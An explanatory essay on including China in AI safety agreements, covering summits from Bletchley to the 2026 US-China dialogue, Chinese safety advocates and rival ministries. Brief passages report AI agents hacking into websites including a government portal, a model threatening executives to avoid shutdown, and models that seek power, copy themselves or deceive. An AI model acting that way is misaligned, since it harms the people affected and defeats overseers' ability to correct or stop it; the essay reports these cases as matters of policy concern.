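# Including China in AI safety agreements, and whether it strengthens safety advocates inside the Chinese government

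## What has China been included in so far, and why is its inclusion disputed?

Governments have met regularly since 2023 to discuss the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence. China, which has the largest AI industry after that of the United States, has attended some of these meetings and signed some of their texts, but not all. Western politicians and analysts disagree about how far to include it. They mostly argue about whether China's leaders would keep a promise and what they would gain by making one. Some supporters of engagement (any organised contact with China on AI safety, from scientists' meetings to binding agreements) also make the empowerment argument, which is that contact with foreigners gives safety advocates in China more influence over policy, against officials who put growth, control or military advantage first. These advocates are Chinese scientists, scholars and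 former officials who press for measures against catastrophic AI risk.

### The quarrel over Bletchley Park

In autumn 2023 the British government invited China to the first international summit on AI safety, held at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. Liz Truss, a former prime minister, wrote to her successor, Rishi Sunak, urging him to reconsider. She argued that Britain should work with its allies and not with "those seeking to subvert freedom and democracy". Sunak kept the invitation open, and China sent a delegation. Chatham House's *Balancing China's role in the UK's AI agenda* (2023), published two days before the summit, still treated Chinese attendance as uncertain. Beijing had accepted, but Washington had just tightened its controls on exports of advanced AI chips to China, and a day later Xi Jinping had announced a Global AI Governance Initiative that opposed "unilateral coercive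 measures".

Supporters of the invitation pointed to China's importance in AI. Sunak told his critics that there could be "no serious strategy for AI without at least trying to engage" the leading AI powers. Horsfall added, in an opinion article from the weeks after the summit titled *For global AI regulation to succeed, China must have a seat*, that China was second only to the United States in AI investment and had moved faster than the US, the EU or Britain to regulate the technology. He argued that a global problem of this kind can't be solved without China's agreement.

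Opponents did not trust Beijing. Truss wrote that "no reasonable person expects China to abide by anything agreed to" at such a summit. Some of the grounds for suspicion came from the British government itself. Chatham House recounted that the government had called China an "epoch-defining and systemic challenge" in its 2023 foreign-policy review, kept the Chinese firm Huawei out of the country's 5G network, and joined its allies in blaming Chinese state-backed hackers for the 2021 attack on Microsoft Exchange.

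Horsfall conceded that Truss might well be right about compliance but still thought the invitation correct. The two views are fairly easy to reconcile, because the Bletchley declaration contained almost nothing that a government could breach. Truss's objection has far more force against an agreement that limits what a state may build. The public dispute of 2023 was about China as a single actor, and in these two accounts of the exchange, neither politician raised the effect of an invitation inside the Chinese government.

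### Frontier AI, loss of control and *anquan*

The Bletchley summit dealt with frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, was frontier AI when the delegates met but no longer is. An agreement about frontier AI therefore needs either a definition that changes with the technology or regular renegotiation.

Loss of control is a situation in which an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot stop or correct it. China and the other governments that signed the Bletchley Declaration listed problems of control alongside deliberate misuse and accepted that the resulting harm could be catastrophic. In 2023 loss of control was mostly a forecast, but by the end of 2026 governments had incidents to discuss. Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form* lists, among the concerns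 that Washington and Beijing share, OpenAI agents (programs that carry out tasks online by themselves) that hacked into websites, including an Australian government portal. These agents acted against their operators' intentions, but safety advocates most fear a system that nobody can switch off or correct.

Chinese uses one word, *anquan* (安全), for both safety and security, which makes translation difficult in all the talks. The word covers accidents, crime, national security, and the security of Communist Party rule. A Chinese official who mentions AI *anquan* may want to stop models from helping someone build a biological weapon, stop chatbots from producing forbidden political opinions, or both. An English interpreter has to choose one word, and a foreign delegate who hears "AI safety" can wrongly conclude that the two sides have the same agenda when their agendas only partly overlap.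 China's signature on a text about safety is therefore weak evidence of what its government worries about.

Diplomats call talks between governments Track 1. Track 2 talks are between private experts, such as scientists or retired officials, who can suggest ideas without committing anyone to them. In Track 1.5 talks, serving officials join private experts, often on the understanding that the officials speak only for themselves. The summits and bilateral meetings in the table below are Track 1. Most safety advocates are not serving officials, so the empowerment argument depends heavily on how Track 1.5 and Track 2 talks connect to the government meetings.

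### Four things that go by the name of inclusion

People who argue about including China often mean quite different things by "including". The least demanding form is signing a declaration. A government endorses a public statement of principles, and no court or inspector checks whether it follows them, so a government that doesn't mean what it signs can sign almost as easily as one that does.

A bilateral dialogue is a series of talks between two governments, and it may produce no text. Its value depends on which officials attend, how often they meet and whether they have the authority to answer questions about AI development in their own country. Judging a dialogue therefore requires information about the meetings, which governments tend to keep private, whereas a declaration can be judged from its text.

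Several governments have founded AI safety institutes to study or test frontier AI for serious risks. These institutes compare methods and run joint tests through a technical network, where members learn how other countries probe a model for dangerous abilities. Some of that knowledge would also help an attacker, so governments have more reason to restrict membership in the network than to restrict who signs a declaration.

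Accepting a binding agreement with verification is a much greater commitment, because the parties take on legal duties and each can check that the others keep them without having to trust them. In arms control, these checks have included inspections and satellite observation. No government has yet accepted such an agreement on frontier AI. The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024, binds the countries that ratify it, but it creates no inspections of AI models, and China took no part in drafting it.

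These acts also involve different Chinese people. A diplomat can sign a declaration with little technical advice, whereas a joint test of a model needs engineers. Anyone who claims that inclusion strengthens a particular group of Chinese experts has to say which kind of inclusion would do so.

### What China joined, declined and was left out of

| Date and forum | Who spoke for China | Promise | China's part, and whether the text binds |
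|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023, Bletchley Park summit | Wu Zhaohui, vice-minister of science and technology | A declaration on identifying the risks of frontier AI and building policies to meet them; on the second day, a separate statement on testing models | Signed the declaration, absent from the testing statement. Neither binds |
| May 2024, Geneva talks with the United States | Yang Tao, head of the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania | No joint text; an exchange of views | Took part. Nothing to bind |
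| May 2024, Seoul summit | A delegation at the ministers' session | A leaders' declaration; a ministers' statement on thresholds for severe risk | Signed neither. Neither binds |
| November 2024, Biden and Xi in Lima | Xi Jinping | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | Both governments published the point. A political statement, not binding |
| November 2024, International Network of AI Safety Institutes, San Francisco | Nobody | Joint testing and shared research | Not a member. Not binding on members |
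| February 2025, Paris summit | Zhang Guoqing, vice-premier | Inclusive, trustworthy and sustainable AI | Signed; the United States and Britain did not. Not binding |
| February 2026, New Delhi summit | A government delegation | Wider access to AI; secure and trustworthy systems | Endorsed, as did the United States. Not binding |
| 2023, 2024 and 2026, summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) | Tan Jian, ambassador to the Netherlands, in The Hague; delegations later | Responsible military use of AI | Endorsed the text of The Hague (2023), declined those of Seoul (2024) and A Coruña (2026). None binds |
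| August 2025, UN General Assembly | China's UN mission | A 40-member scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI governance | Joined the consensus. The resolution creates the two bodies and sets no limits on AI |
| July 2025, World AI Cooperation Organization | Li Qiang, premier | An international body for AI cooperation, with Shanghai as its intended seat | China's own proposal, which set no limits on AI development |

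The table includes both cases where China refused to sign and cases where it was excluded, and the two carry different lessons. Horsfall reports that Chinese officials attended both days at Bletchley but were not invited to a public meeting on AI's safety and security risks. China was not among the governments behind the second-day statement on model testing, and a year later the network of AI safety institutes formed without it. China launched its own counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), in February 2025. In Seoul, by contrast, a Chinese delegation attended the ministers' session, but China is not among the signatories. A Chinese company, Zhipu AI, did sign the voluntary safety commitments that sixteen developers made at the same summit. China also attended the military summits of 2024 and 2026 and again declined to sign.

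The United States did not sign the Paris statement, and neither it nor China signed the A Coruña text on military AI. A critic who takes a missing signature as proof of bad faith would have to judge the United States the same way.

China's later summit signatures are also weaker evidence of a commitment to safety, because the summits changed their subject. The Bletchley Declaration was about severe harm from frontier AI. The Paris text was largely about access, sustainability and work, and the New Delhi text was largely about spreading the technology's benefits. The Chinese government had asked for a similar focus from the start. At Bletchley, Wu Zhaohui called for cooperation "to share AI knowledge and make AI technologies available" to the public as open source. Counting three signatures from four summits therefore overstates how far Beijing has committed itself on catastrophic risk, since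 the Bletchley signature is the relevant one.

The same summit also led to a less visible role for China in a scientific assessment that Britain had commissioned, now called the International AI Safety Report. Governments nominated experts to the report's advisory panel, and China chose Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The panel doesn't negotiate commitments, but it puts a Chinese scientist in regular contact with foreign colleagues about these risks.

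The nuclear statement of November 2024 is the most concrete promise in the table, because it specifies a decision and who must make it. It contains no verification, so each side has only the other's word. It is hard to see what an inspector could look at, since the software in a nuclear command system is among a state's most secret possessions.

Beijing has meanwhile put effort into forums where it doesn't need an invitation. According to The Free Press Journal, Xi has urged the United Nations to take a leading role in regulating AI. Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization at the Shanghai AI conference in July 2025. At the following year's conference, China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly from the Global South, according to Asia Times (2026). In these forums, Western governments are the ones who must decide whether to take part.

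### The agreement of September 2026

Official AI talks between Washington and Beijing resumed in 2026 as part of a wider trade truce. Donald Trump visited Beijing in May. Specialists convened by Stanford's DigiChina project for *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* saw uncertain promise in the new consultation channels the two sides had announced. Reuters reported plans for an AI dialogue in July, according to Asia Times. The two countries' trade negotiators discussed AI on the weekend before Xi's return visit in September, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent used the meetings to work on a line of communication for AI incidents.

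The White House published its fact sheet on the results, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), late on Friday 25 September, and China's State Council published its version the next day. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints the AI passages from both, which match in substance. The two governments set up a dialogue to exchange views on risks and benefits, and agreed to establish a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents.

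The American and Chinese texts differ slightly. The Americans call the forum the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", and the Chinese call it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The next exchange was due "by November 2026" in the American text and "in November" in the Chinese one. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) also gives November. Both texts refer to the *next* exchange, which suggests that the two sides counted their September conversations as the first.

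Researchers use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical AI far beyond human ability. Trump uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, and on 22 September he announced that his administration would do the same in official communications. The White House then said that both leaders had agreed on the new term. According to The Straits Times' *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI*, China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", and neither confirmed nor denied Trump's claim that Xi liked the phrase. The label itself makes no substantive difference, but the two governments could not publish one account of what they would call the technology, and a binding agreement would need them to agree on much harder definitions.

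The leaders also described the purpose differently. Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reports that before the summit Trump wrote that he wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is" and that China's position was the same. The Chinese record of the talks on 24 September, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), reports that Xi said AI "must be kept under human control" and that the two countries should jointly prevent its misuse. In the same passage he said that they should draw on each other's strengths and "not guard against each other". A reader in Washington could take that last phrase as a complaint about chip controls. The passage therefore contains both a safety advocate's main demand and a commercial one, and readers can't tell from it which mattered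 more to the people who drafted it.

AI was one item in a large package. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* places it within an eight-point consensus that Beijing announced. The American fact sheet, which Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) reprints, ranges from tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods in each direction to coal purchases and two giant pandas for the Atlanta zoo. At Bletchley, a vice-minister of science spoke for China. In 2026, Bessent and his Chinese counterparts in trade talks handled the subject. This matters for the empowerment argument because AI now had the attention of much more senior people who were not specialists in it.

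Of the four kinds of inclusion, this is a bilateral dialogue, with a telephone line added. The passages that both governments published contain no duty to report anything and no means of checking what the other side reports. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it unclear which incidents would be serious enough to use the channel for and what each side would tell the other.

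### Did the November exchange take place?

On 10 November Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York, "We have begun that important work by establishing a new dialogue", according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. He meant that the work of setting up the dialogue had begun, not that a meeting had taken place. The rest of his prepared remarks concerned future steps. He said Trump's meeting with Xi in Shenzhen the following week would advance the dialogue, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), and he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. He described the incident channel as something they had agreed to establish.

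The Shenzhen meeting took place on 19 November, on the margins of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit, and negotiators were due to settle the details of the channel that day, Daily Sabah reported. No details were announced afterwards. According to the summary in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*, China's record of the meeting included a promise of "an action plan" for a stable relationship in general. The White House had not yet issued its own record when CNA wrote.

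Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Taken literally, this goes much further than the Biden-Xi statement of 2024, which covered only nuclear weapons. But both governments put the 2024 commitment in writing, while the 2026 promise rests on what Bessent, an American official, told the press. A week later, Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how it would work.

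Trump made his own announcement the same day, telling reporters at the White House, "President Xi and I agree that we're going to do some joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), a report from the American public radio network NPR, calls this a new move from a president who had argued that regulation would help China win, and adds that he gave no details of what the guardrails would be or when anyone would negotiate them. A day earlier, in Shenzhen, he had rejected "any form of globalist regulation". He may object to worldwide rules but accept a private arrangement between the two powers, as his phrase "the two of us" suggests, or he may have no particular plan.

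The same week, however, on 16 November, the Commerce Department tightened its chip controls again, this time against Chinese firms that rent computing power in data centres abroad. In the interview about human control, Bessent said that American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. The timing was similar in October 2023, when new chip controls came a few weeks before Bletchley. China attended as planned both times, so export controls have not so far been enough to keep Beijing away from meetings about AI, though they may affect its willingness to make commitments there.

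On 3 December The Free Press Journal, relaying the South China Morning Post, reported that the status of both the dialogue and the incident channel was unclear. Bessent and his Chinese counterpart, Vice-Premier He Lifeng, had apparently not held a follow-up meeting on the subject in Shenzhen. At a forum in Hong Kong, Gong Ke, who directs a Chinese institute for AI development strategy, said the two governments should put the incident mechanism into practice by aligning their definitions of an AI accident and deciding which incidents each must report.

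According to the American account, AI came up when the two presidents spoke, but as of early December there was no public record of a session of the dialogue with a date, a delegation or an agenda. Officials may have met without announcing it, as they often do. If the presidents' conversation counts as the exchange, the deadline was met. Otherwise, there is no public evidence that the November round took place. The next occasion was to be the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Trump would go there weaker than he was in September because the Democrats had won both chambers of Congress on 3 November, and an analyst whom CNA interviewed thought he now had less room to deliver what he had promised.

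## Who in China argues for AI safety, and who are their rivals in government?

He Lifeng, the vice-premier who negotiates with Scott Bessent on trade and now also on AI, headed China's economic planning commission from 2017 to 2023. An official with that background has to get technical advice on AI from ministries, which have very different jobs, or from scientists outside them. The empowerment argument rests on the assumptions that some of these scientists worry about catastrophic risk, that some of the ministries resist them, and that foreigners can tell who is who. Some scientists certainly do worry about catastrophic risk, but it is harder to tell which ministries resist them. Two accounts written two years apart put some of the same ministries on opposite sides.

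### From the Party centre to the ministries

Xi Jinping and the Politburo, the roughly two dozen officials at the top of the Communist Party, set the general direction. The State Council, China's cabinet, turns it into plans, and ministries and regulators write the detailed rules. Five of these bodies matter most for AI. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) is the economic planning agency that He Lifeng used to run. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) oversees manufacturing, telecoms and software, and the Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) oversees research. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) regulates the internet, including what chatbots may tell their users. The Ministry of State Security (MSS) is the civilian intelligence service and also guards the Party against political threats at home.

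The lead on AI policy has moved between agencies. Singer and Sheehan (2025), of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, divide Chinese AI policy since 2017 into eras with different leading agencies, the first led by the Ministry of Science and Technology. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) became the most visible regulator once chatbots arrived. In 2024 an expert told the China Media Project, which studies Chinese media and politics, that the leadership had come to see AI as a question of national power, and no longer mainly as a problem of public opinion that it could leave to the CAC. More ministries then had a claim on AI policy, and an adviser with good contacts in one could find that another now made the decision.

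With the national AI law, for example, scholars could draft frontier-safety provisions but had no way to settle a dispute between ministries. They began writing their own versions after the government announced plans for a law in June 2023. *AI Policy in China*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes two of them, one from the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences and one from a group under Zhang Linghan, a law professor who also sat on a United Nations advisory body on AI. Both drafts had provisions on frontier safety and special requirements for AI systems above a certain size, with exemptions for open-source models. According to The Economist's *Is Xi an AI doomer?* (2024), the law quietly dropped off that year's agenda because of a turf war between regulators, and the official responsible for writing it warned against putting either safety or expediency first. Beijing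 confirmed in May 2026 that it was speeding up work on a law, The Free Press Journal reported, but China still had none in December.

### How an adviser reaches a decision-maker

Chinese academics work more closely with government than most Western academics do. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes them as a main channel for policy ideas and as frequent advisers to senior Party leaders. University presidents are generally Party officials themselves. Professors at Tsinghua University in Beijing, where several safety advocates work, therefore already have some connection to the government.

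Some posts bring advisers closer to decision-makers. Counsellors of the State Council advise the cabinet directly, and Xue Lan of Tsinghua is one of them, according to *Where Does China Stand in the AI Wave?* (Bit Wise, 2024). Expert committees serve a single ministry or subject. The Ministry of Science and Technology's committee on AI governance had seven members in 2024 and can draft texts that the ministry then publishes. Members of the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference, a national advisory assembly, can submit proposals to the government. They include Zhou Zhonghe, an evolutionary biologist who moderated a public discussion of AI risks with Xue in 2024. Zhou also belongs to the Chinese Academy of Sciences, which also advises on science policy.

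State laboratories and ministry institutes have a different kind of access to officials, because they test models and can bring them the results. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, which belongs to MIIT, runs such tests, as do the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. Singer and colleagues found that the tests range from checking for outputs that embarrass China to checking whether a model would help someone make dangerous chemicals, and that the quality of the tests is sometimes unclear.

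The most direct route is a Politburo study session, at which a scholar lectures to the country's leaders. Gao Wen, a computer scientist whose view of safety is rather different from Xue's, gave the lecture on AI in October 2018. Business executives also meet the leaders. DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, had met both Premier Li Qiang and Xi within weeks of the company releasing its R1 model in January 2025. All these posts and meetings let people present their views but not vote on decisions. They are also open to people who want faster development, so a safety advocate's access has to be compared with theirs.

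### Advocates with a government role

Xue Lan has the best formal access of the advocates. He has a background in engineering and public policy, directs Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance and is dean of Schwarzman College. He chaired MOST's committee when it called, in its 2021 ethical norms, for AI to always stay under human control. In 2024 he and his co-authors warned in *Science* of "an irreversible loss of human control over autonomous AI systems". He also led the drafting of a paper by several Chinese institutions that treats AI safety as a global public good. He signed two of the first three statements of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists.

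Zeng Yi, China's nominee to the advisory panel of the International AI Safety Report, sits on the same MOST committee. He is a professor at the Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation and directs the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, which appears to test Chinese models for dangerous behaviour. He has warned the UN Security Council that advanced AI could lead to human extinction. In May 2023 he signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Economist reported that he believes a sufficiently general AI would eventually see humans as humans see ants.

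Zhou Bowen directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a government-backed research centre, and his standing depends on what it builds and publishes. Its rule of thumb for development, the "AI-45° Law", is that safety should improve as fast as capability, following the diagonal on a graph of the two. The laboratory's framework for frontier risk, which no company has to follow, turns this into thresholds. A yellow line is an early warning that calls for stronger safeguards. A red line marks an intolerable danger, and development or release of a model that crosses it should be suspended. Staff of Concordia AI, an AI safety consultancy, contributed to a report that applied the framework to more than 20 models in seven areas of risk, according to the notes for *Chinese AI*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution.

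Fu Ying, a former vice-minister of foreign affairs and ambassador to Britain, no longer holds office. She now heads Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, which has long held talks with American think tanks on AI and national security. In 2019 she led the writing of principles that included keeping AI safe and controllable. At the Paris summit in February 2025 she shared a panel with Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who chairs the International AI Safety Report. Silicon UK's *International Tensions Surface At Paris AI Summit* describes a testy exchange in which she thanked him for the report, called it "very, very long", and said she had not finished it. She also argued that open-source models are easier to regulate. Bengio replied that they could also be easier to exploit, though he granted that outsiders can spot their problems more easily. Fu Ying's argument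 fits China's commercial interests, since many Chinese developers release their models openly, but it is also a respectable position in the technical debate.

### Advocates without one

Andrew Yao is the most eminent of the seven and holds only academic posts. He is the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, computer science's highest honour, and dean of Tsinghua's College of AI. Founders of several leading AI start-ups studied in his undergraduate programme, the Yao Class. He is one of the main conveners of IDAIS and, like Xue, co-wrote the *Science* article. He is blunter than most of his colleagues, both in China and abroad. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2024, he compared advanced AI to a new species far more powerful than humans and said that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated". A year later he cited a case in which an AI model tried to avoid a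 shutdown by sending threatening emails to company executives.

In June 2024 Xi sent Yao a letter of praise, which The Economist read as one of several signs that Xi was listening to people who shared Yao's concerns. A public letter from Xi protects a scientist's reputation, but this one praised Yao's scientific work, which Xi could admire without accepting his warnings.

Zhang Ya-Qin used to be president of Baidu, the Chinese search and AI company, and is now dean of Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research. He signed the Center for AI Safety's statement and served as a senior adviser to the International AI Safety Report. He is probably valuable to the other advocates because of his business experience, which makes it hard for opponents to dismiss him as an academic who doesn't know what regulation costs.

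Brian Tse is the furthest from the state. He founded Concordia AI, which has offices in Beijing and Singapore, and he has to rely on the usefulness of its research. On its website, Concordia scores 47 Chinese and foreign frontier models on capability and safety, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China*. Some of its findings are awkward for Chinese firms. It found that only five of the ten leading Chinese firms reported the results of safety evaluations between June 2025 and May 2026, according to NDTV's *As US Warns Of AI Risks, China Calls It 'Fear Marketing'*. In a Reuters report published by CNA, *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, Tse said that Chinese and American experts "largely agree on AI risks" but differ over how to frame and rank them.

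Yao, Xue, Fu Ying and Zeng also helped to build CnAISDA, which gives them a shared platform abroad. The seven are less uniform than a list of their names and signatures can suggest. Someone who signs one sentence about extinction may not have worked out what to do about it. The essay *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* calls the views of three other senior figures broadly reasonable but "somewhat fuzzy" in the details. Xue, who drafts policy, and Zhou, whose laboratory sets thresholds, have been more specific.

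### The bodies with other priorities

In *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*, Channing Lee (2026) sorts the ministries by purpose. She puts the MSS and the CAC on the side of "control", meaning the Party's command of information and social order, and the NDRC and MIIT on the side of "speed". Lee works at the Special Competitive Studies Project, a Washington think tank that wants the United States to stay ahead of China in technology. The table follows her division where possible, and its last column lists what doesn't fit.

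| Body | Work on AI | Main priority | What does not fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| NDRC | Helps carry out "AI+", the programme to spread AI through the economy | Growth and adoption | Issued a policy on AI agents with the CAC and MIIT in May 2026 that lists loss of control as a risk |
| MIIT | The other main agency for "AI+" | Growth and adoption | Shares responsibility for rules on labelling AI-made content; told researchers in 2024 to test models for threats to humans |
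| MOST | Oversees research and, with other bodies, its ethical review | Faster development, at least in 2024 | Its expert committee called for human control in 2021 |
| CAC | Regulates content and registers models | Political control | Supervises the standards body behind China's AI safety framework, which covers loss of control |
| MSS | Intelligence and political policing | Political control | Its minister also wants China to build up its own technology |
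| Armed forces | Military uses of AI | Military advantage | Nothing in published doctrine |
| Local governments | Pay for computing centres and court AI firms | Growth, and credit with the centre | Beijing has a municipal safety institute, under Zeng Yi |

The labelling rules show how easily the camps overlap. Labelling AI-generated videos helps the CAC trace political forgeries. MIIT oversees the software and phone makers that must apply the labels, so the growth ministry helped write a control measure. The overlap is greater in the agent policy of May 2026, in which the economic planner, the industry ministry and the internet regulator jointly told developers to improve their ability to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour by agents. Businesses won't hand work to an agent they can't stop, so here a ministry that wants fast adoption has its own reason to care about control.

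Among these bodies, the CAC has the powers a safety regulator would need. Developers must register their models with the authorities and get approval before release. In 2023 Chinese companies held back chatbots for months while the CAC finished its rules. The CAC used that power mainly to keep politically forbidden content out of chatbots' answers, and no law requires developers to test whether a model could help someone make a chemical or biological weapon. A safety advocate might reasonably see the CAC as the most useful ally in the government and also worry about what it would do with more power. Lee adds that fear of a political violation is usually the most immediate constraint on Chinese developers, which leaves them less attention for distant catastrophic risks.

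The armed forces are harder to observe. They have discussed "intelligentization", the use of AI throughout warfare, for more than a decade, and the 2019 defence white paper made it a formal objective. Lee finds little in their public doctrine to suggest that any group within them favours restraint. This is weak evidence about officers' private opinions, since a Chinese officer with doubts would be unlikely to publish them.

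Local governments push for growth with less of a plan. Daniel Fu (2025), in *PRC Elites Voice AI-Skepticism*, quotes the Party secretary of Guangxi, a southern region of little importance in AI, who said that it "cannot be absent" from the industry. Pan Helin, an economist on one of MIIT's expert committees, warned that local governments' tax breaks and investments could create overcapacity. In July 2025, Xi complained that officials always propose the same few projects, listing AI first, and asked whether every province should be developing them. He was objecting to waste, not to dangerous models. Safety advocates could still benefit if the central government limited local spending, even if it did so for reasons other than safety.

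### Doomers and accelerationists, or control and speed?

In 2024 The Economist divided China's elite into the same two camps as Silicon Valley. "Doomers" fear that AI will destroy humanity and tend to want stricter rules, while "accelerationists" stress its benefits and want fewer. It named Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Xue and Zeng as doomers, called them "increasingly influential" and said that the Party listened to them. It named Zhu Songchun and Yin Hejun, the science minister, as accelerationists. Zhu directs a state-backed programme to develop human-level AI and has compared its importance to China's drive for nuclear weapons and satellites under Mao. Yin called development China's greatest source of security in an article.

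Lee rejects this framing and argues that the main dispute in China is between control and speed. In her view, the people The Economist called doomers are a small community focused on the risks of frontier AI, and they appear to have far less institutional authority than either the security or the industrial bureaucracy.

The two accounts disagree most clearly about the ministries. In 2024 The Economist reported that MIIT had raised safety concerns, while MOST and the economic planners wanted faster development and most security officials feared falling behind America more than they feared AI. In 2026 Lee places MIIT on the side of speed and the MSS on the side of control, and she mentions MOST's role in ethics review when describing the frontier-risk community. Of the bodies both discuss, the accounts agree only about the NDRC, the economic planning agency, which both place on the side of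 faster development.

Some of this may be real change. In 2025 the State Council launched "AI+", which gave MIIT a target of over 70 per cent adoption of AI agents and new smart devices by 2027. But much of it arises because The Economist asked who takes catastrophic risk seriously, while Lee mostly asked who limits AI for political reasons. A security official who censors chatbots and also wants China to build the best models would count as an accelerationist on the first question and a supporter of control on the second. Departments within a large ministry also want different things, and one article by a minister can't represent them all.

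Individuals don't always stay in one camp either. Daniel Fu quotes the same Zhu Songchun as a critic of the AI boom, which Zhu called "exciting on the surface, but chaotic when it comes to substance". Zhu thinks that large language models get too much attention and basic research too little. The CAC's chief engineer, Sun Weimin, has also called large models overhyped. These sceptics doubt that current AI is powerful enough to justify the spending, whereas Yao fears that it will become too powerful. The sceptics and Yao might support the same restriction at first, then disagree as soon as the models improve.

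Lee is right that the advocates lack powerful offices. None of the seven runs a ministry or a regulator, and the committee that Xue chaired advised MOST, which is no longer the lead agency on AI. But formal authority is an incomplete measure of influence when, as The Economist put it, the decision comes down to what Xi thinks. A scientist with no office can matter a great deal if Xi listens, and stop mattering when he turns to someone else. The Economist's evidence was a letter, study sessions and wording in Party documents, which supports the claim that the leadership had heard the warnings much better than the claim that the doomers were winning. Both accounts also depend on what people in China say in public, and *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate* (Yaqiu Wang, 2026) attributes the quietness of the public debate to "control, not consent".

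It would be more useful to compare positions issue by issue. The CAC, the NDRC and MIIT have already signed the same policy on agents that escape their operators. Several laboratories test for biological weapons, though no law requires it. No ministry favours slowing the development of frontier AI, and neither did the prominent experts who discussed it in Hong Kong in December 2026.

### The Hong Kong forum of December 2026

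The International AI Cooperation and Governance Forum met at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology on 2 December. Tsinghua and the National University of Singapore jointly organised it, according to DonanımHaber's Turkish report *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı*. Two days earlier, the heads of the two leading American developers, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI, had published essays about the speed of AI. Both said their companies had slowed internal development in recent months. Amodei proposed principles for legislation, including a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors with little human involvement.

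Gao Wen, the scientist who lectured to the Politburo in 2018, rejected slowing down AI development. He directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on the national strategic advisory committee on AI. "Development is paramount," he said, according to a South China Morning Post report relayed by The Free Press Journal. He argued that regulators should work on making AI trustworthy and not hold back progress over any single worry. He said any restrictions should apply to systems that could exceed their original design limits or rewrite their own goals. He also said that cooperation between China and the United States would speed up progress in AI, while conflict would hurt both countries.

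Gong Ke, a former president of the World Federation of Engineering Organizations, objected to the people making the appeal. He said evidence and market forces should set the pace, not powerful figures with vested interests. He argued that AI is an engineering system that humans build, not an uncontrollable force of nature. His model was civil aviation, where innovation continues under strict safety rules, and he called for mandatory incident reporting. The comparison supports more regulation than his remarks about markets suggest, because an airliner can't carry passengers until a regulator has certified it.

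Xue Lan, who moderated the panel, cautioned that the developers of the most advanced systems may be unable to predict when a model will exceed its limits. The panellists reportedly agreed that the industry is already dealing with recursive self-improvement. According to DonanımHaber, Xue said that this process has begun and thought that better monitoring of models might be a sounder response than slower development.

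Gao shares some of the safety advocates' concerns, so calling him an accelerationist and Xue a doomer would be too simple. In 2021 he co-wrote a paper on the dangers of artificial general intelligence and possible countermeasures, which Sheehan (2024), in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, cited as one sign of concern in China's scientific elite. He would restrict systems that outgrow their design or change their own goals, which are the same systems that worry Yao and Bengio. But an expert can worry about loss of control for years without supporting a general slowdown. When IDAIS met in Beijing in March 2024, its statement called on researchers to shut down models that seek power, copy themselves or deceive. A developer whose models did none of these things could still go as fast as it liked.

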